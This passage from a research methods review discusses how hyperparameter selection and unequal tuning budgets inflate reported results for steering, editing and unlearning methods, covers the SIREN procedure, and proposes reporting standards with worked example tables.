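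The searches may also have been too narrow. For six of the eight methods with a learning rate, the selected rate was at one end of the search range on each model, usually the top, so a rate outside the range might have done better. KL Min is the clearest case. It worked on LLaVA at 5 × 10⁻⁵, but the search on Qwen3-VL stopped at 2 × 10⁻⁵, where the method removed almost nothing. This limit, rather than the model, could explain KL Min's fall from third place to seventh.

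### Choosing on the reported scores

Chen and colleagues compared ten methods on MLLMU-Bench, which uses invented people. They trained 150 settings in all and chose one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) for each method. Three scores from 0 to 1 summarise the results:

- Forget Quality combines failure on questions about forgotten people with similarity to a model that never saw them.
- Model Utility combines accuracy on retained people with seven general benchmarks.
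- Robustness measures resistance to attempts to recover the forgotten material, including jailbreaks, altered images and further training.

Chen and colleagues selected the checkpoint with the highest average of Forget Quality and Model Utility, using the same data on which they calculated the published scores. Both scores therefore include a selection effect, and they acknowledge that the scores "may be optimistic".

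Robustness was measured only after the checkpoints were chosen, so luck on those tests could not have affected the choice. But part of Robustness repeats the forgetting test after a change to the model. If it uses the same questions, some of the luck that helped a checkpoint get chosen could also raise its Robustness score.

| Method | Settings | Forget Quality | Model Utility | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
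| No unlearning | – | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.759 |
| Gradient ascent | 3 | 0.774 | 0.066 | 0.881 |
| MANU | 3 | 0.684 | 0.439 | 0.758 |
| GradDiff | 9 | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.760 |
| KL Min | 9 | 0.694 | 0.391 | 0.767 |
| MMUnlearner | 9 | 0.739 | 0.411 | 0.745 |
| SMFA | 9 | 0.712 | 0.148 | 0.778 |
| NPO | 27 | 0.749 | 0.382 | 0.757 |
| RMU | 27 | 0.707 | 0.428 | 0.760 |
| UNDIAL | 27 | 0.722 | 0.454 | 0.745 |
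| MIP-Editor | 27 | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.773 |

GradDiff scores best on forgetting, UNDIAL on utility and gradient ascent on robustness. However, UNDIAL ties for last on robustness, and gradient ascent is last on utility. The two most robust methods, gradient ascent and SMFA, each damaged the model so badly that it scored zero on six of the seven general benchmarks. That damage could explain their robustness, since a model that can't answer anything won't output what it was meant to forget.

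These two failures probably result from the range of settings searched. A method that changed nothing would score 0.554, the original model's average of Forget Quality and Model Utility. Gradient ascent scored 0.420 and SMFA 0.430, so the selection rule would almost certainly have picked much gentler settings if the search had included them. Chen and colleagues tried learning rates of 1, 2 and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for gradient ascent, whereas Chew and colleagues selected 10⁻⁶ for the same method on LLaVA.

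GradDiff and MIP-Editor tie for the best average of all three scores, at 0.647, compared with 0.622 for no unlearning. GradDiff had a third as many settings as MIP-Editor, so a larger search can't explain its position. But its multiple-choice accuracy on one set of retained people fell from 37% to 1%, so some of its apparent forgetting may be a general failure to answer such questions. The tie also depends on using an ordinary average. With a harmonic mean, which penalises weak scores more heavily, MIP-Editor would be first and GradDiff fifth.

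Chew and colleagues report that MANU beat GradDiff in earlier work on MLLMU-Bench, which they list among the benchmarks with a shared configuration. When each method is tuned separately, GradDiff leads on the selection score by 0.591 to 0.562. The reversal is consistent with an untuned baseline in the earlier work, but GradDiff was also tuned over nine settings, compared with three for MANU.

### Thirty settings against three

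Comparing methods without tuning can favour whichever one suits the shared configuration, but tuning them on the same data used to report results favours methods with more settings to try.

Suppose that methods A and B are equally good, and that every setting of either has a true accuracy of 50%. A researcher tries three settings of A and 30 of B on the same 200 questions, and any two settings' results have a correlation of 0.8. By the formula for the selection effect, the best scores will be too high by these amounts on average:

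Method A: 0.85 × 1.58 = 1.3 points. Method B: 2.04 × 1.58 = 3.2 points.

B therefore appears about 2 points better. Ignoring ties, each of the 33 settings is equally likely to come first, so B will win 30/33 (91%) of such comparisons.

In practice, some settings are better than others, so the last column of the next table assumes that true accuracy varies between settings by the same amount for both methods, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each cell gives the average reported score of A, then B.

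| Settings tried (A, B) | Questions used to choose | All settings equal | Settings differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 30 | The reported ones | 51.3, 53.2 | 54.4, 60.7 |
| 3, 30 | Separate ones | 50.0, 50.0 | 54.0, 59.7 |
| 30, 30 | The reported ones | 53.2, 53.2 | 60.7, 60.7 |
| 30, 30 | Separate ones | 50.0, 50.0 | 59.7, 59.7 |

Scoring on separate questions removes the overstatement, but B still leads by nearly 6 points when the tuning budgets differ, because the researcher searched harder for a good setting for B. That lead would hold up on new questions, but it isn't evidence that B is the better method. Equal budgets alone remove the lead but leave both scores too high. Only the last row, which combines separate questions with equal budgets, gives a fair ranking and accurate scores.

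### Which fault matters more

In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) measured both faults in their own AutoML system, software that chooses and tunes models automatically. The system had chosen among dozens of models using the test data, and had taken a median of 120 seconds per dataset when the limit was meant to be 60. After they corrected both problems, the share of datasets on which it beat its two competitors fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. Choosing on the test data accounted for 4.8 points of this drop, and unequal computing time accounted for most of the rest.

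When models get equal tuning budgets, tuning on the test set seems to change their rankings little. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 image and text classifiers, trying 30 settings per search. Choosing settings on test data instead of validation data raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.7 to 1.6 points on two smaller datasets. The ranking of models stayed the same on three of five benchmarks, and only one neighbouring pair swapped places on each of the other two. But they warn that a model tuned on test data has an advantage over one tuned on validation data. Their results also don't cover searches of unequal size, such as those in Chen and colleagues' study.

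Even when every method gets the same tuning budget, that budget may be too small to rank them reliably. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compared reinforcement-learning methods using up to 200 settings for each. Agreement with the final ranking rose quickly over the first 10 to 25 settings. If unlearning is similar, searches of three to nine settings may be too small to produce a stable ranking.

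### Equal budgets and separate data in practice

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a framework for text models, comes closer to giving each method an equal tuning budget. It allowed 27 trials for each of eight methods, although the grids it lists range from 20 to 27 settings. By contrast, *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) tried seven settings for GradDiff and 21 for RMU, and didn't tune gradient ascent separately.

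Dorna and colleagues defend tuning on the forget set. They argue that an operator knows exactly what the model should forget and can therefore reasonably keep adjusting the method until that material is gone. This argument justifies tuning and testing on the same facts, but not on the same pictures or wordings, and it doesn't apply to the knowledge the model should keep.

Their results also show how much the rankings depend on what the tuning rule measures. They chose settings by the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, and GradDiff ranked first on that measure, with 0.87. When they added a privacy score, which checks whether the model behaves like one that never saw the forgotten data, GradDiff came last, with 0.009, because it had suppressed the answers too strongly to match such a model. A gentler GradDiff setting might have ranked higher, but the tuning rule favored strong suppression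 and didn't include privacy.

*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) does not rely on a single tuning rule. It gives every method nine runs in one experiment, and it generally widens each search until it covers the extremes, which would have helped with KL Min. It then reports the Pareto frontier, the settings that no other setting beats on both forgetting and retention. Readers can weigh forgetting against retention themselves, but a frontier drawn from test scores can still be affected by the selection effect.

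Tuning on something other than the final test can also save money. Yüce and colleagues used an automatic score partly because one pass of their final evaluation cost about $180. In multimodal unlearning, a researcher could choose settings with some images of each concept and reserve others for the final test. Chew and colleagues recommend this for benchmarks with more training images than theirs.

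## Reporting standards for intervention results

The retests of steering, editing and unlearning suggest nine rules for reporting a new result. Each guards against an error that affected at least one published claim.

### State the selection rule and the number of settings

A paper should list the settings its researchers tried, including in informal trials, and state which score and data they used to choose among them. Readers need this to estimate the selection effect.

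The rule for choosing a setting should be exact enough for another team to pick the same one. The description Li and colleagues gave for Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) is not that exact.

Papers often omit how they searched for their hyperparameter settings. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference. Of these, 92% described how they split their data and 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of settings tried and 8% gave the limits of the search.

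### Choose settings on separate data

The reported test should not include questions used to choose the intervention's setting. Reusing those questions inflated the gains only slightly in Ye and colleagues' steering experiments, but far more in Hu and Tang's prompt searches with 16 questions.

The validation data should also cover the damage researchers want to avoid. Goyal and Daumé's validation set had no jailbreak prompts, and Kelkar and colleagues' selection rule did not account for readability.

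### Compare with a tuned prompt

An intervention should beat the simplest alternative, which for steering is usually a prompt. Few-shot prompting beat ITI on LLaMA-7B, and most of Deshpande and colleagues' steering configurations did no better than plain prompting. For editing, the simplest alternative is to put the new fact in the prompt, and for unlearning it is a filter that blocks hazardous questions.

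The method compared with an intervention needs as many tuning attempts as the intervention. Zhang and colleagues simulated two equally good systems, one with 50 candidate settings and the other with three. The system with 50 settings had the higher best score 94% of the time.

Which method is better can also depend on the tuning budget. Dodge and colleagues compared two text classifiers and found that logistic regression had the higher expected score when a researcher could try fewer than 10 settings, while a small neural network did better with more. They point out that when budgets are unequal, a win for the method with the smaller budget still holds, since more tuning would only help it. If the method with the larger budget wins, the budget may be the reason.

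A comparison can be unfair even when every method gets the same number of attempts, because one method's search range may exclude its good settings. This probably happened to KL Min on Qwen3-VL.

### Include random directions

A steering paper should report the effect of random vectors applied at the same layer and strength. Without this control, readers may credit a vector with an effect that almost any disturbance would produce. Random vectors produced more than half of the purpose-built vector's effect on sycophancy in Qwen 3 32B, but almost none of ITI's gain on LLaMA-7B.

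One random vector isn't enough as a control for steering, because the effects of random vectors vary widely. Kelkar and colleagues used ten. A comparable control for unlearning would be to make the model forget an unrelated topic and measure how far its score on the original topic falls.

### Keep one setting for every test

If researchers choose an intervention's strength separately for each test, they can report good scores that no single setting achieves together. For DoLa on Qwen 2 72B, the threshold that was best for one TruthfulQA metric badly lowered another. Choosing the threshold separately for each metric would have hidden most of the damage.

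FaithSteer-BENCH uses one steering strength for all eight of its behaviours. That is stricter than necessary for a vector that targets only one behaviour, but the tests of that behaviour and its side effects should all use the same strength.

### Test other data, written answers and attacks

At least one test should use a dataset from another source, one should have the model write its own answers, and one should try to defeat the intervention. Written answers are needed because near-perfect scores in knowledge editing collapsed when the model had to write its own answers. Pres and colleagues also include open-ended text among their four properties of a good evaluation. The right attack depends on the claim. Steering against overrefusal could be tested with jailbreak text, and unlearning with indirect questions, or with further training if the weights are public.

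*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, June 2026) shows how much results can depend on the choice of dataset. The researchers trained four small models on ordinary tasks such as maths problems and science questions. They then gave the models 1,840 harmful requests from four safety benchmarks, and Llama Guard 3 judged the answers.

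After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the maths problems in GSM8K, its rate of harmful answers was well below the original model's on the SORRY-Bench benchmark but above it on another, BeaverTails-Intent. A researcher with only one of these benchmarks could have concluded that the training made the model safer or more dangerous, depending on which one they used. The original model gave harmful answers to only about 5% of all requests, so some of the difference between benchmarks could be noise. The study covers ordinary fine-tuning rather than steering, editing or unlearning, but the same benchmarks and judges could be used to test those.

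After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-4B often answered harmful requests with a single letter. The safety judge, Llama Guard, labelled many of these replies unsafe, even though a single letter can't help anyone do harm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the coherence of answers alongside their safety. This matters for steering too, because strong steering can also make a model's text incoherent.

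### Give intervals and effects on individual questions

An average gain can hide many questions on which the intervention does harm. Let b be the share of questions that change from wrong to right, and c the share that change from right to wrong. For N questions:

gain = b − c

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²) / √N

Suppose two interventions each gain 12 points on 500 questions. The first corrects 12% of the answers and makes no right answer wrong, so its standard error is 1.5 points. The second corrects 40% of the answers but turns another 28% from right to wrong, so its standard error is 3.6 points. An operator would worry only about the second, even though the average gain is the same. Contrastive activation addition also moved the model the wrong way on many questions, which the usual average did not show.

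The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If 15 of them reword the same fact, N should be the number of facts, not the number of questions. The Challenger unlearning test, for example, has only 25 facts.

### Release every setting's scores

A full table of results lets readers check the choice of settings and see how sensitive the method is to them. Such a table would have shown which threshold produced DoLa's published scores.

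Dodge and colleagues show how to use such a table to estimate what a smaller search would have found. If a researcher tries n settings at random, the expected best score is:

Σ v × [F(v)ⁿ − F(v⁻)ⁿ]

The sum runs over the observed scores v. F(v) is the share of settings that scored v or less, and F(v⁻) is the share that scored less than v. Suppose four settings scored 50, 52, 54 and 60. The expected best score is 54 for one attempt, 56 for two and about 58 for four. A user who can make only two attempts should expect a best score of about 56, even though the paper's best score is 60.

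This calculation needs no new experiments, but it assumes a random search. The scores are still partly due to luck, so the curve shows the value of more tuning but doesn't remove the selection effect.

### Have another team rerun the result

A rerun can catch errors that the original researchers can't see. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced AlphaEdit's editing scores almost exactly, but not its scores for generated text.

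Releasing code makes a rerun possible but doesn't guarantee that it will reproduce the results. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) describes a special issue of a sociology journal whose editors tried to reproduce 12 papers using the papers' code and data. After 13 months and dozens of emails, they had reproduced seven. Including a script that produces every table, and listing the version of each software package, would make results easier to reproduce.

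The second team should also use some new questions, since an exact rerun would reproduce any lucky score.

### How SIREN works

Sometimes researchers finish a search with several good candidates and have too few questions for separate validation and test sets. SIREN, the procedure that Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026, lets the same questions help choose among the candidates and measure their performance. It has six steps:

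1. Finish the search and freeze a shortlist of settings. The main experiments kept six or ten.
2. Run every setting on the shortlist on questions that the search did not use.
3. Split these questions randomly in half. Use the accuracies on the scoring half to give each setting a weight.
4. Calculate the weighted average of the settings' accuracies on the held-out half.
5. Repeat with new random splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.
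6. Use a bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval.

If s_k is the accuracy of setting k on the scoring half, its weight is:

exp(s_k/τ) / Σ exp(s_j/τ)

A small τ gives nearly all the weight to the best setting, and a large one spreads the weight evenly.

For the bootstrap, SIREN calculates how much each question contributes to the final estimate. A question contributes directly when it is in the held-out half and indirectly, by changing the weights, when it is in the scoring half. SIREN subtracts the average contribution from each question's contribution, multiplies each result by a random number from a normal distribution, and adds up the products. Repeating this 2,000 times shows how much the estimate would vary with different questions, without a new search or new model answers.

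### What SIREN guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough questions, a 95% interval contains the true value about 95% of the time. The guarantee also covers several systems and tuning budgets at once if the researcher chooses the comparisons in advance. It assumes that the shortlist stays fixed and that the evaluation questions are independent of the search.

In a simulation with 50 equally good settings and 500 questions, an ordinary interval around the best score contained the true value 49% of the time, compared with 94% for SIREN's interval.

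However, the "true value" here is the performance of the weighted mixture, which can differ greatly from that of the best setting. The main experiments used τ = 1, which is very large for accuracies between 0 and 1. If one setting on the shortlist is 60% accurate and the other nine are 50% accurate, the best one gets 11% of the weight at τ = 1, and SIREN estimates about 51%. At τ = 0.02, it gets 94% of the weight, and the estimate is about 59%. The estimate at τ = 1 would be misleadingly low for an operator who plans to use the best setting.

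This also affects the evidence that ordinary reporting is too optimistic. Across 176 combinations of model, subject, search method and budget, the best score differed from the mixture's value by an average of 1.85 points. Zhang and colleagues found a difference of only 0.22 points when they compared the best score with the value of picking the single best setting. That second comparison treats the observed scores as the true ones, so it probably underestimates the effect of luck. But the formula for the selection effect also gives less than the 1.85-point average, at most about 1 point for ten settings and 1,100 questions at a correlation of 0.8.

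SIREN doesn't show how well a new search would do or whether the result holds on another dataset, and it can't correct a bad scoring rule. Zhang and colleagues tested it on prompts and decoding choices, not on safety interventions. For researchers who have enough questions and will release one setting, an ordinary test set is simpler and measures the setting people will use.

### Existing checklists

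Two published checklists cover parts of this standard. Dodge and colleagues wrote one for natural language processing experiments. The other, REFORMS, has 32 items and was written by 19 researchers from several fields for studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim, such as one about how predictable people's lives are.

| Requirement | Dodge and colleagues | REFORMS |
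|---|---|---|
| Selection rule | Yes | Yes |
| Number of settings tried | Yes | Asks for tuning details |
| Separate tuning and test data | Asks for details of the splits | Yes |
| Suitable baselines | No | Yes |
| Random-direction controls | No | No |
| Evidence from other data | No | Yes |
| Adversarial tests | No | No |
| Uncertainty | Variation between settings | Intervals or standard errors |
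| Code | A link | Code and a script for all results |

REFORMS excludes research that mainly develops new methods, and most steering papers fall into that category. But Kapoor and colleagues say that parts of REFORMS could help such research, especially when benchmark results influence how people use a method. Benchmark results have this influence on safety interventions. A claim that steering makes a model safer is a claim about future users' requests, so researchers should say which requests they mean and why the benchmark represents them.

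Some evidence suggests that checklists change behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues report that in 2018 about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, included code and data. After the conference introduced a checklist in 2019, the figure rose to over 75%, even though sharing remained optional. Other changes in the field may have contributed.

### Preregistration

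Preregistration means writing down what a study will do, and what the researchers expect to find, before running it. In *Preregistering NLP research* (2021), van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer wrote that the practice was increasingly common in medicine and psychology, but that language-processing researchers rarely discussed it. They favour registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan before the results exist. Hu and Tang's experiments on self-improvement loops are a recent example of preregistered work on language models.

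For a safety intervention, the plan could list the settings, the selection rule, the test sets and the main score. Fixing these in advance would prevent some choices that held-out data can't prevent. For example, Kelkar and colleagues disclosed that they had left two roles out of their main analysis. A plan that named the roles in advance would have ruled out that choice.

Researchers can't foresee every problem when they write a plan. For example, an intervention strength may pass the selection rule but produce gibberish. Researchers should be free to depart from the plan if they report the change and the original result.

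### A model results table

Suppose researchers build a steering vector to stop a model from agreeing with users' mistaken opinions. They try 50 settings (10 layers at five strengths each) on 300 validation questions and choose the most accurate. They also choose the best of 50 prompts in the same way. The table below gives invented percentages, where higher is better. The random-vector column shows the average score of ten random vectors.

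| Test | Questions | Unmodified | Best prompt | Random vectors | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on the test questions | 500 | 52.0 | 62.4 | – | 66.0 |
| Held-out | 500 | 52.0 | 61.0 | 54.0 | 64.0 |
| Other dataset | 500 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 59.0 | 64.0 |
| Written answers | 300 | 61.0 | 66.0 | 61.0 | 66.0 |
| Refusals under jailbreak | 400 | 88.0 | 87.5 | 86.0 | 81.0 |

The next table gives the gains over the unmodified model in percentage points, and the percentages of questions on which steering helped and on which it hurt. The first row shows what the researchers would have reported if they had used the test questions to choose the setting. The other rows all use the one setting that did best on the validation questions.

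| Test | Gain | 95% interval | Helped, hurt | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on the test questions | 14.0 | – | 20, 6 | – |
| Held-out | 12.0 | 7.8 to 16.2 | 18, 6 | 0.86 |
| Other dataset | 6.0 | 1.9 to 10.1 | 14, 8 | 0.43 |
| Written answers | 5.0 | 0.1 to 9.9 | 12, 7 | – |
| Refusals under jailbreak | −7.0 | −10.5 to −3.5 | 3, 10 | – |

The first row has no interval because the usual formula does not account for the selection. The last two rows don't list a share of the gain that survived because they measure something different from the original gain.

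Selection explains 2 of the 14 points, close to the 2.2 that the formula predicts for 50 equally good settings with a correlation of 0.8. The further fall from 12 points to 6 reflects differences between the datasets, plus some noise. It can't come from choosing the setting, because both rows use the same setting and neither set of questions was used to choose it.

Steering shows a smaller gain when compared with the best prompt, beating it by 3 points on the held-out questions and matching it on written answers. If 11% of the held-out answers are right only with steering and 8% only with the prompt, the interval for the 3-point difference runs from −0.8 to 6.8.

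An honest summary would be: "The best of 50 settings raised accuracy by 12 points on new questions and by 6 on another dataset. It was not clearly better than a prompt, and it reduced refusals of jailbreak requests by 7 points." A summary based on the first row would include only a 14-point gain.

### Cost

Choosing settings on separate validation data doesn't have to require more model answers. In the example, trying 50 settings on the 500 test questions would take 25,000 answers. Trying them on 300 validation questions takes 15,000. Testing the unmodified model, the chosen prompt, the chosen vector and ten random vectors on the 500 test questions takes another 6,500, for a total of 21,500.

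Tuning the prompt is the largest extra expense, adding 15,000 answers. A team that can't afford it could try fewer settings of both methods. If judging answers costs more than generating them, the team can choose settings with an automatic score and use the expensive judge only for the final test, as Yüce and colleagues did. The first row of the model table is also optional. It helps measure the effect of selection, but operators need only the held-out result.

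### Small datasets

Some benchmarks have too few questions to split into separate tuning and test sets. Cross-validation, which Li and colleagues used for ITI, can help because each question is used for testing once. The selected setting may differ between rounds, so the average result describes the tuning procedure rather than one setting.

Small datasets give imprecise estimates whatever procedure is used. In a simulation of SIREN with ten settings and τ = 0.1, the average 95% interval was 13 points wide with 100 questions, 5.5 with 500 and 2.7 with 2,000. If an intervention's gain is smaller than the uncertainty, researchers should report that the dataset can't show whether the intervention helped.

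Unlearning researchers can't hold out facts, but they can hold out wordings, question types and images.

### Users who will retune

The published setting often hardly matters because users will choose their own for each new model, as Yang and colleagues found for unlearning.

Users who retune still need to know how well a newly tuned setting works on new requests, and a score from the tuning questions overstates that for them too. They also need the list of settings and the selection rule to repeat the search. Dodge and colleagues' curve would show them how many attempts to plan for.

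Many users can't repeat the whole tuning search because they lack labelled examples of the attacks or mistakes they want to prevent. On one of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's datasets, a method's whole advantage over ordinary training depended on tuning with such examples. A developer who expects users to retune should therefore test the method with only the data users will have.

### A minimum version for small teams

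A team with little time or computing power could do the following:

- Write down the settings and the selection rule before the search, and publish both.
- Split the questions once, and choose the setting on the smaller part.
- Compare the result with the best of an equal number of prompts and with three random vectors.
- Run the same setting on one other dataset that requires written answers, and on one set of attacks.
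- Publish every setting's validation score and the model's answer to every test question.

This version leaves out the full rerun by another team, but the published answers let others check the scoring without running the model.

Using fewer questions to choose a setting than to test it makes good use of limited data. Suppose a team has 200 questions and 20 settings whose true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the settings' results have a correlation of 0.8, choosing with 50 questions instead of 100 lowers the chosen setting's true accuracy by only about 0.6 points on average and leaves 150 questions for the test instead of 100. For an intervention that corrects 18% of answers and makes another 6% wrong, the larger test narrows the 95% interval from about 9 points either way to 8. That is enough to distinguish the 12-point gain from zero, but probably not a 5-point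 gain.
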